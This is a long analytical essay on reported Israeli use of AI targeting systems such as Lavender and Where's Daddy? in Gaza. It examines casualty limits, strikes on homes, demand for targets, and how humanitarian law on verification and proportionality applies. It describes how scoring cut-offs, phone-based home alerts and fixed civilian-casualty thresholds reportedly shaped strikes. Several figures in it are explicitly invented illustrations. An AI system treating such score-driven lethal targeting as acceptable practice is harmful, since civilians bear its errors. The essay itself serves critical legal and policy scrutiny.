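The IDF's defenders think this misreads the purpose of the number. *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, a September 2026 report by the Media Line news agency in the Jerusalem Post, argues that calculating collateral damage is not in itself evidence that an army is targeting civilians. On this view, an army that did not care how many civilians it killed would have no need to count them, but commanders have to estimate the harm before they can decide whether it is excessive or find ways to reduce it.

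The law supports this part of the defence. Mark Lattimer wrote in Lawfare in November 2023 that a commander who knows or suspects that civilians will be at the site of an attack must estimate the harm to them. He added that harm an attacker expects is not an accident, even if it is not the aim. The calculation therefore shows that officers knew, or thought they knew, roughly how many deaths they were approving, but it cannot show that Israel wanted civilians dead.

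The estimate can also save lives by changing how forces carry out a strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave the Media Line the example of a building with another building on one side and open ground on the other. The direction of the attack could determine whether the neighbours are in the blast area. Software that models the surroundings can help planners choose the direction and the weapon.

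Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped set up the IDF's procedures for protecting enemy civilians almost 20 years ago, describes the estimated number of civilian casualties as a planning tool. In *The Truth Behind the Film "Naza" (Collateral Damage)*, Zehavi (2026) says officers use it to decide whether to strike, who has the authority to approve the strike, and which munitions to use. If the estimate is 500, she says, they must reduce it, for example by calling for an evacuation, or cancel the strike. A veteran air force colonel similarly told Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, that planners assess the risk to civilians at every stage. War on the Rocks describes a similar formal process in the US, where a strike may proceed only if the projected harm is below an authorised threshold.

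On this view, officers need permission to exceed the limit and must still judge each strike within it. The IDF says that it individually assesses the advantage and harm for every target, and Zlochin notes that the IDF deployed around 100 military lawyers within hours of the Hamas attack to review proposed strikes.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths could be especially valuable in an angry army. B. said that everyone in his operations room had lost people on 7 October. Some officers might have accepted 50 civilian deaths to kill one militant if each had been free to decide for himself, and a fixed limit would have stopped them.

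The Media Line report also uses Abraham's own work against the film. His 2024 investigation repeatedly describes the damage estimate as a condition that a strike had to meet, and mentions strikes that did not go ahead. C., an officer who used several of the automated programs, spoke of attacks being "averted". B. complained that when the limit fell to five, his unit found it "really difficult" to attack, because it could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Both were criticising the process and had no reason to invent a safeguard, so their accounts count strongly against the claim that the army bombed without any restraint.

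### When officers use the ceiling as a permission

The order of 7 October gave officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, but having that authority is different from having a good reason to use it. If a strike on a junior militant would risk 14 lives, an officer who treats 20 as a ceiling still asks whether killing this man is worth that, while an officer who treats it as permission asks only whether 14 is less than 20. The second officer no longer judges the strike, because command has already decided what a junior militant is worth, without knowing which militant or which family it would be.

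Abraham's sources describe the second practice. They said the limits applied to all suspected junior militants, without anyone examining the military advantage case by case, and that fixing the number in advance saved time. C. said that for junior targets the "only question" was whether the collateral damage allowed an attack on the building. A. said that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. A. worked in a target operations room, so he was better placed than most analysts to see how officers applied the limit, but he may not have seen what a more senior commander or a lawyer considered afterwards.

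The refused strikes fit both accounts, so they don't settle the matter in the army's favour. By B.'s account, his unit could have bombed a junior militant's house with eight civilians inside in the first week, when the limit was 15, but not in the second, when it was five. If command then raised the limit to eight or more, the unit could have bombed the house again. The man's importance and the size of his family stay the same throughout, so this is the change-one-reason test, and changing only command's limit changes the outcome.

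Approval therefore depended on whether the estimated civilian deaths exceeded command's limit as well as on the wish to kill militants, and some families probably survived because of this. But an officer who applied the rule mechanically would have refused exactly the same strikes. To show that officers also exercised judgment, we would need strikes that they refused because the target did not matter enough, even though the expected deaths were within the limit. The strike on the idle guard would be one.

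Abraham's article contains refusals of another kind, but they do not help the defence much. One source said that the army would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise, because killing him without bringing down the whole building would have required an expensive precision bomb. That decision spared the neighbours, but the reason for it was the price of the bomb. Israeli defence sources have reported hundreds of rejections, some of them on grounds of proportionality. These could include cases that would help the defence more, but nobody has published the expected deaths for those strikes or the limits that applied to them.

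Lowering the limit forbade some strikes and sent others to a more senior commander, who was supposed to decide whether the target justified the expected civilian deaths. An officer needed special permission for any strike above the limit. Under the October order, an officer could strike a junior militant without that permission even if 14 civilians were expected to die. After 5 November, the same strike required permission unless the militant posed an imminent threat to troops. Kingsley's reporting does not show how often commanders refused.

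## Home strikes and the demand for more targets

B.'s unit kept running into the casualty limit because, according to Abraham's sources, the army routinely attacked junior militants at home.

### Why officers struck people at home

The army had once reserved strikes on homes for senior commanders, but such strikes reportedly became its preferred method. The officer A. told Abraham that the army bombed people in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

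The main reason the sources gave for striking homes was convenience. A militant might be in a tunnel, a car or a friend's flat, but the surveillance systems could automatically link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. Officers then needed to know only when the militant was there.

Where's Daddy? was one of several programs used to detect when targets were at home. Officers entered names, many from Lavender's list, and the program tracked thousands of people at once. When one of them came home, it alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. One source called this "broad hunting", in which officers entered hundreds of names and waited to see whom they could kill. According to Balmer, officers in *NAZA* said that another signal, the phrase "daddy's home" picked up on a child's phone, was enough to trigger a strike. Human Rights Watch could confirm only the basic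 function of Where's Daddy?, so the rest of this description depends on the officers' accounts.

In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, "it was everyone" Lavender had marked, including some minors. Fairly junior officers could add names. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 in a day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. If a tenth of those names were wrong, as the army's check of Lavender suggested, he put about 120 people under watch by mistake.

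It is hard to tell how many people died in such strikes. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. When relatives die together, a bomb has probably hit a house or a shelter, but their deaths do not show what the target was. The IDF said it was aiming at a tunnel when it hit the Malaka family's house. A strike like that adds to the count even though nobody tracked a man to his home.

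The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants went on for only a week or two, and the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Another source said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E.'s account applies to the whole army, the strikes ended about the time the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender, which contradicts much of the other testimony. But he may have been describing only his own unit.

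The IDF told Abraham that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians and fights from inside civilian buildings. His six sources partly agreed, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools and militants who travelled by ambulance. But they said the home strikes were different, because nobody was fighting from those houses. The army could better defend some of these strikes by arguing that a man who spends his days in a tunnel may be within reach only when he comes up to sleep. That would justify bombing his home as a last resort, but A. said the home was the first option.

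### The choice of bomb

Three intelligence sources said that the army killed junior militants only with unguided bombs. C. explained that precision bombs were in short supply and that "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". CNN reported in December 2023 that US intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the munitions the Israeli air force had used in Gaza were unguided. That figure covers all targets, so it is consistent with what the sources said but does not confirm it.

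The decision to attack a militant at home put his family in more danger than the choice between guided and unguided bombs did. A guided bomb of the same weight would also have brought a small house down on everyone inside, because the size of the warhead largely determines how much a bomb destroys. Guidance matters more to the neighbours, because an unguided bomb is more likely to miss. To spare people elsewhere in the target's building, the air force would have needed a weapon with a smaller effect, such as the "floor bomb" that the sources said was too expensive to use on junior militants. Even that would probably have killed the target's wife and children if they were in the same rooms as him.

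### When the target had left

Where's Daddy? sent an alert when a target arrived home, but the bombing could come hours later. One source described a target who was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., and the army then found out that he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the target was not there, and one said this had happened to him "many times". Kingsley's account of the strike that missed the money changer supports the claim that such delays occurred.

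Even a modest chance of leaving home adds up over such a delay. If one target in twenty leaves in any given hour, about 30 percent will have gone after seven hours. If the air force then bombs a hundred of these houses without checking again, the target will be absent from about thirty of them. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows why even a perfectly accurate alert could not ensure that the target was home when the bomb fell.

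Officers could have checked again just before the strike that the target was home, and one source said they sometimes did. At other times they reasoned that he had been in the house "in the last few hours, so you can just bomb". His phone might not have helped, because a phone that has lost its signal in a tunnel looks much like one switched off for the night. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that Gaza's militants have no real air defences, so aircraft could sometimes have watched the door instead. Watching thousands of houses at once would have been harder, but the army could have struck fewer of them.

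### The demand for more targets

According to Just Security, Israel used to run out of targets in its wars in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023, said in an interview before the war that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. A new system, which it used in the fighting of May 2021, produced 100 a day.

The war required far more targets than that. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Al Majalla's *A look at Israel's AI-generated 'mass assassination factory' in Gaza* compares this with 12,600 targets in Israel's four previous wars in Gaza, which lasted 92 days in total.

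| Period | Targets | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier Gaza wars, 92 days | 12,600 | 137 | Al Majalla |
| First 48 hours of this war | 1,500 | 750 | Ben Daniel |
| First 100 hours | 3,600 | 864 | IDF, in Opinio Juris |
| First 27 days | More than 12,000 | More than 444 | IDF, in Just Security |
| First 35 days | 15,000 | 429 | IDF, in Ben Daniel |

At 100 targets a day, Kochavi's system would have supplied 3,500 in 35 days, less than a quarter of what the army attacked. The rest probably came from the target bank built up before the war, from ground troops who called for strikes, and from faster production once the war began. The pace of attacks was highest in the first 100 hours and then fell to about 370 targets a day, as one would expect if the air force was using up targets it had prepared in advance.

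B., an intelligence officer, recalled that his superiors constantly demanded more targets. "They really shouted at us," he said. C., another officer, described an endless supply, with "another 36,000 waiting" after each strike. They could both be right, because the air force could bomb a man on Lavender's list only when he was at home and the expected deaths were within the limit. A unit could therefore have tens of thousands of names and still have nobody to attack on a given night.

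The demand for more targets also affected how the software was justified. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues in an essay for the AI Now Institute that the justification had been precision, but that in Gaza it became the rate of destruction. She cites the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, who said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, likewise described the strikes as large in scale and "not in a surgical manner". But in December 2023 the IDF was still claiming that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

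Both claims could be true of a single strike, and civilian deaths could still rise. If better software halved the number of civilians killed per strike, but the army tripled its strikes per day, roughly the increase from earlier wars to the first 35 days of this one, civilian deaths per day would rise by half. Ben Daniel makes the same argument without the numbers, writing that greater precision became a reason to use more force.

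The number of targets may also have left less time to check each one. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, suggested to Arab News that there were too many to verify properly. That explanation is too generous to the army, given how many people staffed the target factory.

### "Why not 5,000?"

The best-known account of pressure from political leaders concerns a cabinet meeting on 9 October 2023, about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings and bomb with everything he had.

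Ben Daniel gives this account and credits it to the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Anzalone (2025), in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, written for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, gives the date and identifies the reporter as Nahum Barnea, whose article appeared on Ynet, the newspaper's website. Ben Daniel and Anzalone both retell Barnea's report, so they do not corroborate each other, and neither names Barnea's sources.

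Anzalone writes that Halevi reported 1,500 targets a day, while Ben Daniel writes that Halevi reported 1,500 in total. The IDF's own figures fit Ben Daniel's account better. At 1,500 a day, the air force would have hit more than 6,000 targets in the first 100 hours, but the IDF counted 3,600.

If the account is accurate, the prime minister wanted more destruction than the army had approved targets for. Whether his demand changed what the army did is harder to establish. The meeting cannot explain why command raised the casualty limit, because command had done so two days earlier. Command removed the daily limit of 500 expected deaths the day after the meeting, but nobody has produced evidence that the two events were connected. The air force also never approached the rate that Netanyahu reportedly asked for. If he meant 5,000 targets in the same 48 hours, that would have been 2,500 a day,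 nearly three times the highest average in the table.

Ben Daniel nevertheless takes this exchange to show why AI mattered. He argues that the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could sustain, and that software closed the gap by supplying targets that officers could approve one by one. Without the software, in his view, Israel could not have killed on this scale or given the killing legal sanction. His argument holds only if Halevi's objection was sincere, because an army willing to bomb without approved targets would not have needed software to find them. It also gives AI more weight than the evidence supports. In November 2023, Abraham had described AI as one of three factors, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian casualties. Commanders could have made the other two changes without software.

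### What the procedure can show about intention

Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor argue in +972 Magazine that killing civilians was the purpose of the system, not a "tragic byproduct" of a war against Hamas. They point to the officer who listened to families at home before he cleared the strikes. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." They also argue that the targets had so little military value, and were so often absent, that their presence was incidental, rather than the civilian deaths. They note that a UN commission, leading human rights groups and many scholars have described the campaign as genocide.

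Israel denies this. It told the International Court of Justice, where South Africa has accused it of genocide, that it was acting in self-defence. It says it attacks only military targets and has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields, which Hamas denies.

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. In its September 2025 report, the UN commission inferred that intent from leaders' statements and from a record much wider than the targeting procedure, including the restrictions on food and medical supplies. Testimony about Lavender could support only part of that case.

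Like the casualty estimates, the tracking is strong evidence that officers knew families were likely to be in the homes. An officer who learned from a child's phone that her father was home also learned that there was probably a child in the house. If A. is right that officers chose homes because it was easier, they were also willing to put families at great risk to save effort, but none of this shows that they were trying to kill the families.

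One way to tell whether officers aimed to kill families or accepted their deaths as a side effect is to ask what the officers would have counted as a failure. For B.'s unit, a family at home was an obstacle because it could put a strike over the casualty limit. If the aim had been to kill families, their presence would have favored a strike, and command would have had little reason to lower the limit.

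Some strikes hit homes when the target was absent, and Abraham's sources said that for junior targets the army stopped checking whether the man had died. This is the best evidence for Abraham and Szor's reading, because officers who cared mainly about killing the militant should have wanted to know whether he was there and whether the strike had killed him. But the sources also said that nobody counted the civilians killed in these strikes, and an army that measured success by dead families would have had a reason to count them. The missing checks fit better with an army that measured success by the number of targets it struck. One source described the work that way: "The emphasis was to create as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible."

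This evidence concerns the people who ran the process, whose purposes may have differed from those of the people who started it. D., an intelligence officer, said that nobody had explicitly told his colleagues the goal was revenge, though he thought the policy had an element of it. Szor told Reuters that some of the film's witnesses describe themselves as left-wing. Leaders could have wanted to destroy Gaza without their officers sharing that wish, and officers could have wanted revenge even if their leaders did not want to destroy Gaza.

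The IDF's defence that it examines each target individually has a similar weakness. As Ben Daniel points out, officers can approve every strike on its own merits while the strikes together kill on an enormous scale. A militant's name in each file is evidence of a reason for that strike, but it doesn't show the reason for the campaign as a whole.

Evidence about the campaign's purpose has to come from the people who directed it. Netanyahu's reported words are such evidence, if Barnea's sources remembered them correctly. They express a wish to destroy buildings regardless of their military value, and at least indifference to the people inside. The reported aim of shocking civilians by bombing power targets is more specific. According to Suchman, however, official guidelines required these buildings to contain a military target and to be empty when the air force destroyed them. If officers followed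 those guidelines, the strikes are evidence that the aim was to coerce civilians rather than kill them.

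## Humanitarian law as a check on the process

The IDF says that every strike went through written procedures and several approvals, and that commanders had legal advice. By this account, humanitarian law was part of the process, but it may have affected only the form of approval, for example if a lawyer confirmed that a file was complete and the air force then bombed the house it would have bombed anyway. To protect the people inside, the law had to lead commanders to change or stop strikes that would have broken a legal duty.

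Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to verify targets, refrain from excessive harm and choose the least harmful means. Israel never joined the Protocol, but customary law imposes much the same duties on states whether or not they have joined it.

### Are the tools themselves unlawful?

Michael Schmitt, a West Point scholar, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that there is "nothing inherently unlawful" about using Gospel or Lavender. Many targeting errors happen because someone overlooked or misrouted intelligence, and software that collects everything known about a building or a person makes this less likely. Schmitt even considers it arguable that an army could sometimes break the law by not using such a system, since armies must take feasible steps to verify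 their targets.

Schmitt adds that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the tools, so he assesses them in the abstract. He follows the IDF in describing Lavender as a "smart database" that an analyst can query, with no predictive function. If Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza, as Abraham's sources and the pre-war Unit 8200 talk suggest, he assessed a different program from the one the IDF used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, is less hopeful about the technology in general and warns in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

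Human Rights Watch says Israeli forces are violating the laws of war if they act on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny or additional information and the attacks harm civilians. It also says no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation. The IDF says it follows that rule, so on this point the two disagree about the facts.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further and argue that using software like Lavender leads to systematic violations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock says that everyone in Gaza gets a score and everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes". The German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), reports that the two want such systems shut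 down immediately.

The IDF would dispute that a high score makes a man a target. If an analyst must first find independent evidence, the score only makes him a candidate. Every method, including the use of human informers, will misidentify some people, so expected mistakes alone cannot make a method unlawful. A stronger objection is that the score, as Woodcock describes it, expresses "membership in or closeness to militant groups". Being close to militants is not a ground for attack, so a program that measured closeness perfectly would still mark civilians.

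### Everything feasible to verify a target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Most legal writing about decision-support systems applies this duty to the analyst at the screen. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty begins much earlier. He uses the reported Lavender process as an illustration, without vouching for the reports.

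An army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack. It then chooses a method for sorting people into that class, chooses the features to sort by, and sorts them. Finally, it has to find each person on the resulting list and confirm his identity. A mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian. Wolf imagines an army that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that it is military, but bombs from so high that its pilots hit a similar civilian factory. Care at one stage would not protect civilians if the law allowed carelessness at the next. NATO made a mistake of this kind in 1999 when it bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, which planners had confused with another building.

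On this reading, the duty covers the training examples, features and score cut-off, which people chose before any analyst saw a name. If Abraham's source is right, engineers counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", a mistake that verification should have caught.

States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs, rather than merely possible. Wolf weighs the civilians a check would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or militants who escape. The same check may therefore be required in one case and not in another. For example, halving a program's mistakes saves 20 of every 200 people marked if its error rate is 20%, but only one of every 200 if the rate is 1%.

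His method can be applied to the review in Gaza. If analysts had spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and caught half of the 3,700 supposed mistakes, each man they removed from the list would have taken 20 hours of work. The men's families would have been safer too. The share caught is a guess, but an army with 300 soldiers in one target factory would have trouble showing that 20 hours was too long to spend keeping a man off a bombing list.

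The army's earlier practice also suggests that a check beyond the rating was possible. According to the Washington Post, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence before the war. The army could answer that feasibility depends on the circumstances, and that these were very different when it faced tens of thousands of enemy fighters after a surprise attack. That might justify requiring one source instead of two, but hardly requiring none.

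Wolf's first precaution is to find out how often the system is wrong. The army deserves some credit for reportedly checking several hundred names before it approved Lavender's sweeping use. But once it believed that one name in ten was wrong, it knew that its analysts had many mistakes to find. Wolf would count listening for a male voice as a precaution, because the program may not have used that feature. The check's legal value depends on how many mistakes it catches, and it could not catch any of the men who were wrongly listed.

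Schmitt finds the criticism of the 20-second check "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context". Review of Lavender's output is one step in a series, and judging it fairly requires knowing how the output was generated and what happened afterwards. But he says that some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take very little time to verify, whereas a possible fighter who is not fighting requires "far greater effort". A man at home with his family belongs in the second group. Schmitt calls reports that some analysts accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling".

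Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, considers whether facial recognition could provide the missing check. It can help confirm that the man on camera is the man on the list, but it works badly in dust, in poor light and on moving people. A report on British police trials found that 95 percent of matches were false. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce 200 false matches among 200,000 people (Andersin mistakenly gives 2,000) and about 2,300 among everyone in Gaza.

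Andersin also expects the speed of the recommendations to make officers feel a sense of urgency and therefore trust the recommendations more. Her conclusion is more measured than Woodcock and Rehak's. She thinks facial recognition can support compliance with the law in suitable conditions, and she wants commanders to understand the tools better and take enough time to verify their output.

### How much doubt is too much

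The Protocol also requires that a person whose status is still in doubt after verification be considered a civilian, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out in criticising Lavender. An analyst who finds no evidence either way about a man should therefore not approve a strike on him, but in the check B. described, an analyst who found nothing except a male voice approved the strike.

The army could reply that the rating had already removed the doubt. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much doubt the law tolerates. If any doubt ruled out an attack, nobody could lawfully attack a fighter who wears no uniform. Schmitt and Britain each offer a standard, though neither gives a percentage. Schmitt's is "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person is a lawful target. Britain declared on joining the Protocol that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after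 a commander has assessed the available information.

Suppose ten men have the same high rating and nine of them are militants. An officer who knows only the rating has the same reason to attack each of them, and will kill a civilian if he attacks them all. Some lawyers might accept a one-in-ten risk as reasonable if nobody could learn more. But if an hour's work would probably identify the civilian, the duty to verify requires doing that work before deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. A known error rate of 10 percent therefore cannot by itself justify skipping the check.

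The choice of cut-off raises the same issue for the whole list. In Wolf's example, only half of all militants show every suspicious feature, and 99 percent of the people who show every feature are militants. The table applies these rates to 1,000 militants. It also includes a looser cut-off, with invented figures, that finds 800 of the militants and is right about 95 percent of the people it flags.

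| | Militants marked | Civilians marked | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 500 | 5 | 1 percent |
| Loose cut-off | 800 | 42 | 5 percent |
| People added by loosening it | 300 | 37 | 11 percent |

A commander who looks only at the loose list sees an error rate of 5 percent, but the rate among the names he has just added is more than twice as high. He must weigh whether reaching 300 more militants justifies marking 37 more civilians. The answer could depend on how dangerous the 300 are, but not on whether his unit has used up its list, which was the reason B. gave for attacking "at a lower threshold".

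### Can a limit fixed by rank satisfy the duty?

Proportionality applies to each attack, so a casualty limit for a whole class of targets can replace individual judgements only if every strike within the limit would be proportionate. Command would then have to set the limit for the least valuable man in the class, such as the idle guard whose ammunition depot no longer exists. If killing him would justify at most one civilian death, the limit for junior militants would be one, and any strike expected to kill more civilians would need a separate judgement about its target. A limit of 20 would be enough on its own only if killing the guard justified 20 civilian deaths.

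The IDF's defenders deny that the casualty limit was meant to settle whether an attack was lawful. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* replies to the New York Times that the October order authorised tactical commanders to carry out "(or refrain from)" attacks with higher expected casualties, and that the newspaper presented the limit as a quota for every attack to meet. On this view, the limit determines who may decide on an attack, and their decision must still comply with the law.

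Armies may delegate decisions in this way, so the number 20 was not unlawful in itself. But delegation is lawful only if an officer actually makes the judgement, and officers A. and C. said nobody did for junior targets. The IDF denies that approval was automatic.

Even a conscientious officer would have struggled to judge the military advantage of a strike, which the Protocol requires to be "concrete and direct". A Lavender rating indicates how likely a man is to be a militant, not what he does or how much his death would matter militarily. An officer who knew only that a junior militant was at home could not have known whether the man was a gunner or a guard. That required intelligence about the man's role, which officers did not collect in the shortened review.

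The army's reported reluctance to use expensive bombs on junior militants is indirect evidence that officers thought killing them brought little military advantage. If a target did not justify a costlier bomb, it is hard to see how killing him justified the deaths of 15 of his relatives and neighbours. Scarcity may explain part of the reluctance, but officers still needed to weigh the military advantage against the civilian deaths, and a fixed limit on those deaths let them avoid doing so.

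Uncertainty about the target also changes the proportionality calculation. If nine names in ten are right, seven targets in ten are still at home when the bomb falls, and the family is always there, 63 out of 100 strikes would kill a militant. If officers expected 14 civilian deaths from each strike, about 1,400 civilians would die, or 22 for every militant killed. An officer who weighed 14 civilian deaths against the certain death of one militant would have overestimated the military advantage by more than half.

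Israeli command raised the limit on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack, although the law had not changed. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Israel's military lawyers changed their interpretation of the law to fit new strategies. The higher limit doesn't prove this, because greater danger can make an attack more valuable. Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel on 7 October, which could explain accepting more civilian deaths to kill a man about to join the fighting. That danger is a weaker reason for applying the limit of 20 to militants of every rank until November, since killing a junior militant asleep in Gaza would have done little to prevent the invasion from Lebanon that Israel's leaders feared.

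### Whether the army could lawfully strike at home

Schmitt holds that an army may attack members of organised armed groups even when they are not fighting. The ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat role. On either view, some men on the list were lawful targets at home, but their wives, children and neighbours were not.

The duty to take precautions applies even when a strike would be proportionate. It requires an army to compare the available ways of attacking a target and to avoid civilian deaths where it feasibly can. Suppose a bomb on a commander's house would kill three civilians, and his importance makes this proportionate. The strike on the house is still unlawful if he walks alone to a garage each morning and a drone could hit him there with little risk that he would escape.

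Wolf writes that the reported choice to strike people at home "would appear to maximise the collateral damage caused, rather than to decrease it". The campaign group Mines Action Canada says that striking people at home without confirming how many civilians are there seems to overlook the duty. Human Rights Watch found that four Israeli digital tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations", so even an officer trying to compare two times or places for a strike might have had poor information about both.

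The best legal defence of bombing men at home is that there was often no alternative, as with men who spent their days in tunnels. An army need not wait for a better opportunity that will probably never come. But it has to show that there was no alternative for the particular men it targeted, and officers who start with the house, as A. said they did, have not compared it with any other option.

The army could have used Where's Daddy? differently, since a program that detects a phone arriving at a house can presumably also detect it leaving. Hitting a man in the street would still have required a drone to follow him, and he might have disappeared. But the technology did not require the alert to come when the target joined his family. Somebody chose that timing for everyone whose name officers entered.

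The army has more latitude in choosing weapons. The Protocol does not require precision bombs for every target, and commanders may save scarce ones for the attacks that need them most. They must still consider whether a smaller weapon, or one that destroys a single floor, would spare people in the rest of the building. The army reportedly made a practice of using unguided bombs on junior militants. If officers settled on those bombs before anyone knew who else lived in the building, they did not take this precaution.

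The Protocol also requires attackers to give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. This rule would rarely have helped in a strike on a home, because a call to the family would also have warned the target.

### Thousands of lawful approvals

Even if every strike passed these tests, a thousand strikes that each killed five civilians would kill 5,000 people, and the text of Article 57 sets no limit on the total. Critics of the targeting process think this lets an army give mass killing a legal form. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer in international relations, says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the army's reliance on Lavender lets it "coldly sign off on the systematic targeting of a civilian population".

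In its Kupreškić judgment of 2000, about an attack on a Bosnian village, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might break the law through their cumulative effect. Later that year, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor took the narrower view that individually lawful attacks did not become a crime merely because there were many of them.

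Several states, including Britain, declared when they joined the Protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts. This helps an army justify a strike on a bridge that makes sense only as part of a plan to cut off a region. An army that counts the combined advantage of several strikes should also count the civilian deaths from all of them.

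A more direct reply to the critics is that the policies behind the strikes can be unlawful. The committee that rejected simple addition also wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to evaluate potential targets. This duty concerns how an army organises its work, so an army can breach it before dropping a bomb. Wolf's argument about features and cut-offs supports the same conclusion. An order that let analysts approve men without looking for further evidence would be unlawful if such checks were feasible, because it would guarantee repeated failures to verify targets. Schmitt, who defends the tools, also holds the IDF legally responsible for ensuring that its people use them lawfully, and notes that a state remains responsible even when its soldiers exceed their orders.

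The Protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, so the results of earlier attacks are relevant to later decisions. Shehabi and Lubin (2024), in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War*, argue that the number of civilian deaths creates a strong initial case that Israel had not set its AI tools to minimise harm, even allowing for Hamas's failure to protect civilians. The total alone can't establish that, because an attack's legality depends on what the attacker expected, and the choice of bombs and the casualty limits also raised the toll. But if many more people die than an army's model predicted, the army has to change what it expects from the next strike. Officers told the New York Times that the military seldom counted the dead, which would prevent it from learning that its expectations were wrong.

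*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, looks for such patterns across several wars. It lists "systemic weaknesses and blind spots in military operations" among the causes of civilian harm, along with overly broad ideas of what counts as a military objective. The foreword warns that AI systems can generate targets faster than people can accurately validate them. An investigator who reviewed files one at a time might blame a gap on a hurried analyst and miss that the same gap in a thousand files suggests analysts were following an instruction.

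This reply covers skipped checks, loose cut-offs and casualty limits that officers treated as permission, but not a campaign in which officers verified every target, weighed and minimised the harm of every strike, and still killed tens of thousands of civilians. If Abraham's sources are right, the problems in Gaza were mostly failures of the first kind, which existing rules already forbid. The complaint that the law overlooks cumulative harm is strongest if the IDF's account is true.

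## Which layer of reasons the targeting process followed

A lawyer can find that a strike broke a rule without knowing whose reasons led to it. Finding that out requires applying the change-one-reason test to every layer, from an analyst's judgment of one man to command's rules, the aims of the campaign and the law. Under this test, the process followed a reason if changing only that reason would have changed the output.

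The table gives the results for strikes on suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war, which the witnesses describe in most detail.

| Reason changed | Would the output have changed? | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst doubts that a man is a militant, but his score stays the same | Hardly ever where analysts checked only for a male voice, probably yes where they needed a second source | B., in Abraham; the range of review times in the NZ Herald | Moderate for some units, weak for the whole army |
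| Officers lower the score cut-off | Yes, more men became possible targets | B., in Abraham; the pre-war Unit 8200 talk | Strong for nominations, moderate for strikes |
| Command lowers the casualty limit | Yes, officers had to refuse or refer strikes they could have approved before | Orders described by Kingsley; B.'s memory of a limit of five | Strong |
| The target has little military value | Rarely, though the army used a cheaper bomb | A. and C., in Abraham; denied by the IDF | Moderate |
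| Someone doubts that a man's role makes him a lawful target | Probably not, if his file called him a militant | The shortened check; Tal Mimran's statement that lawyers sometimes rejected targets | Weak |
| Political leaders want fewer strikes | Probably yes, after a delay | RUSI on foreign pressure; the tighter limits of November 2023 | Weak |

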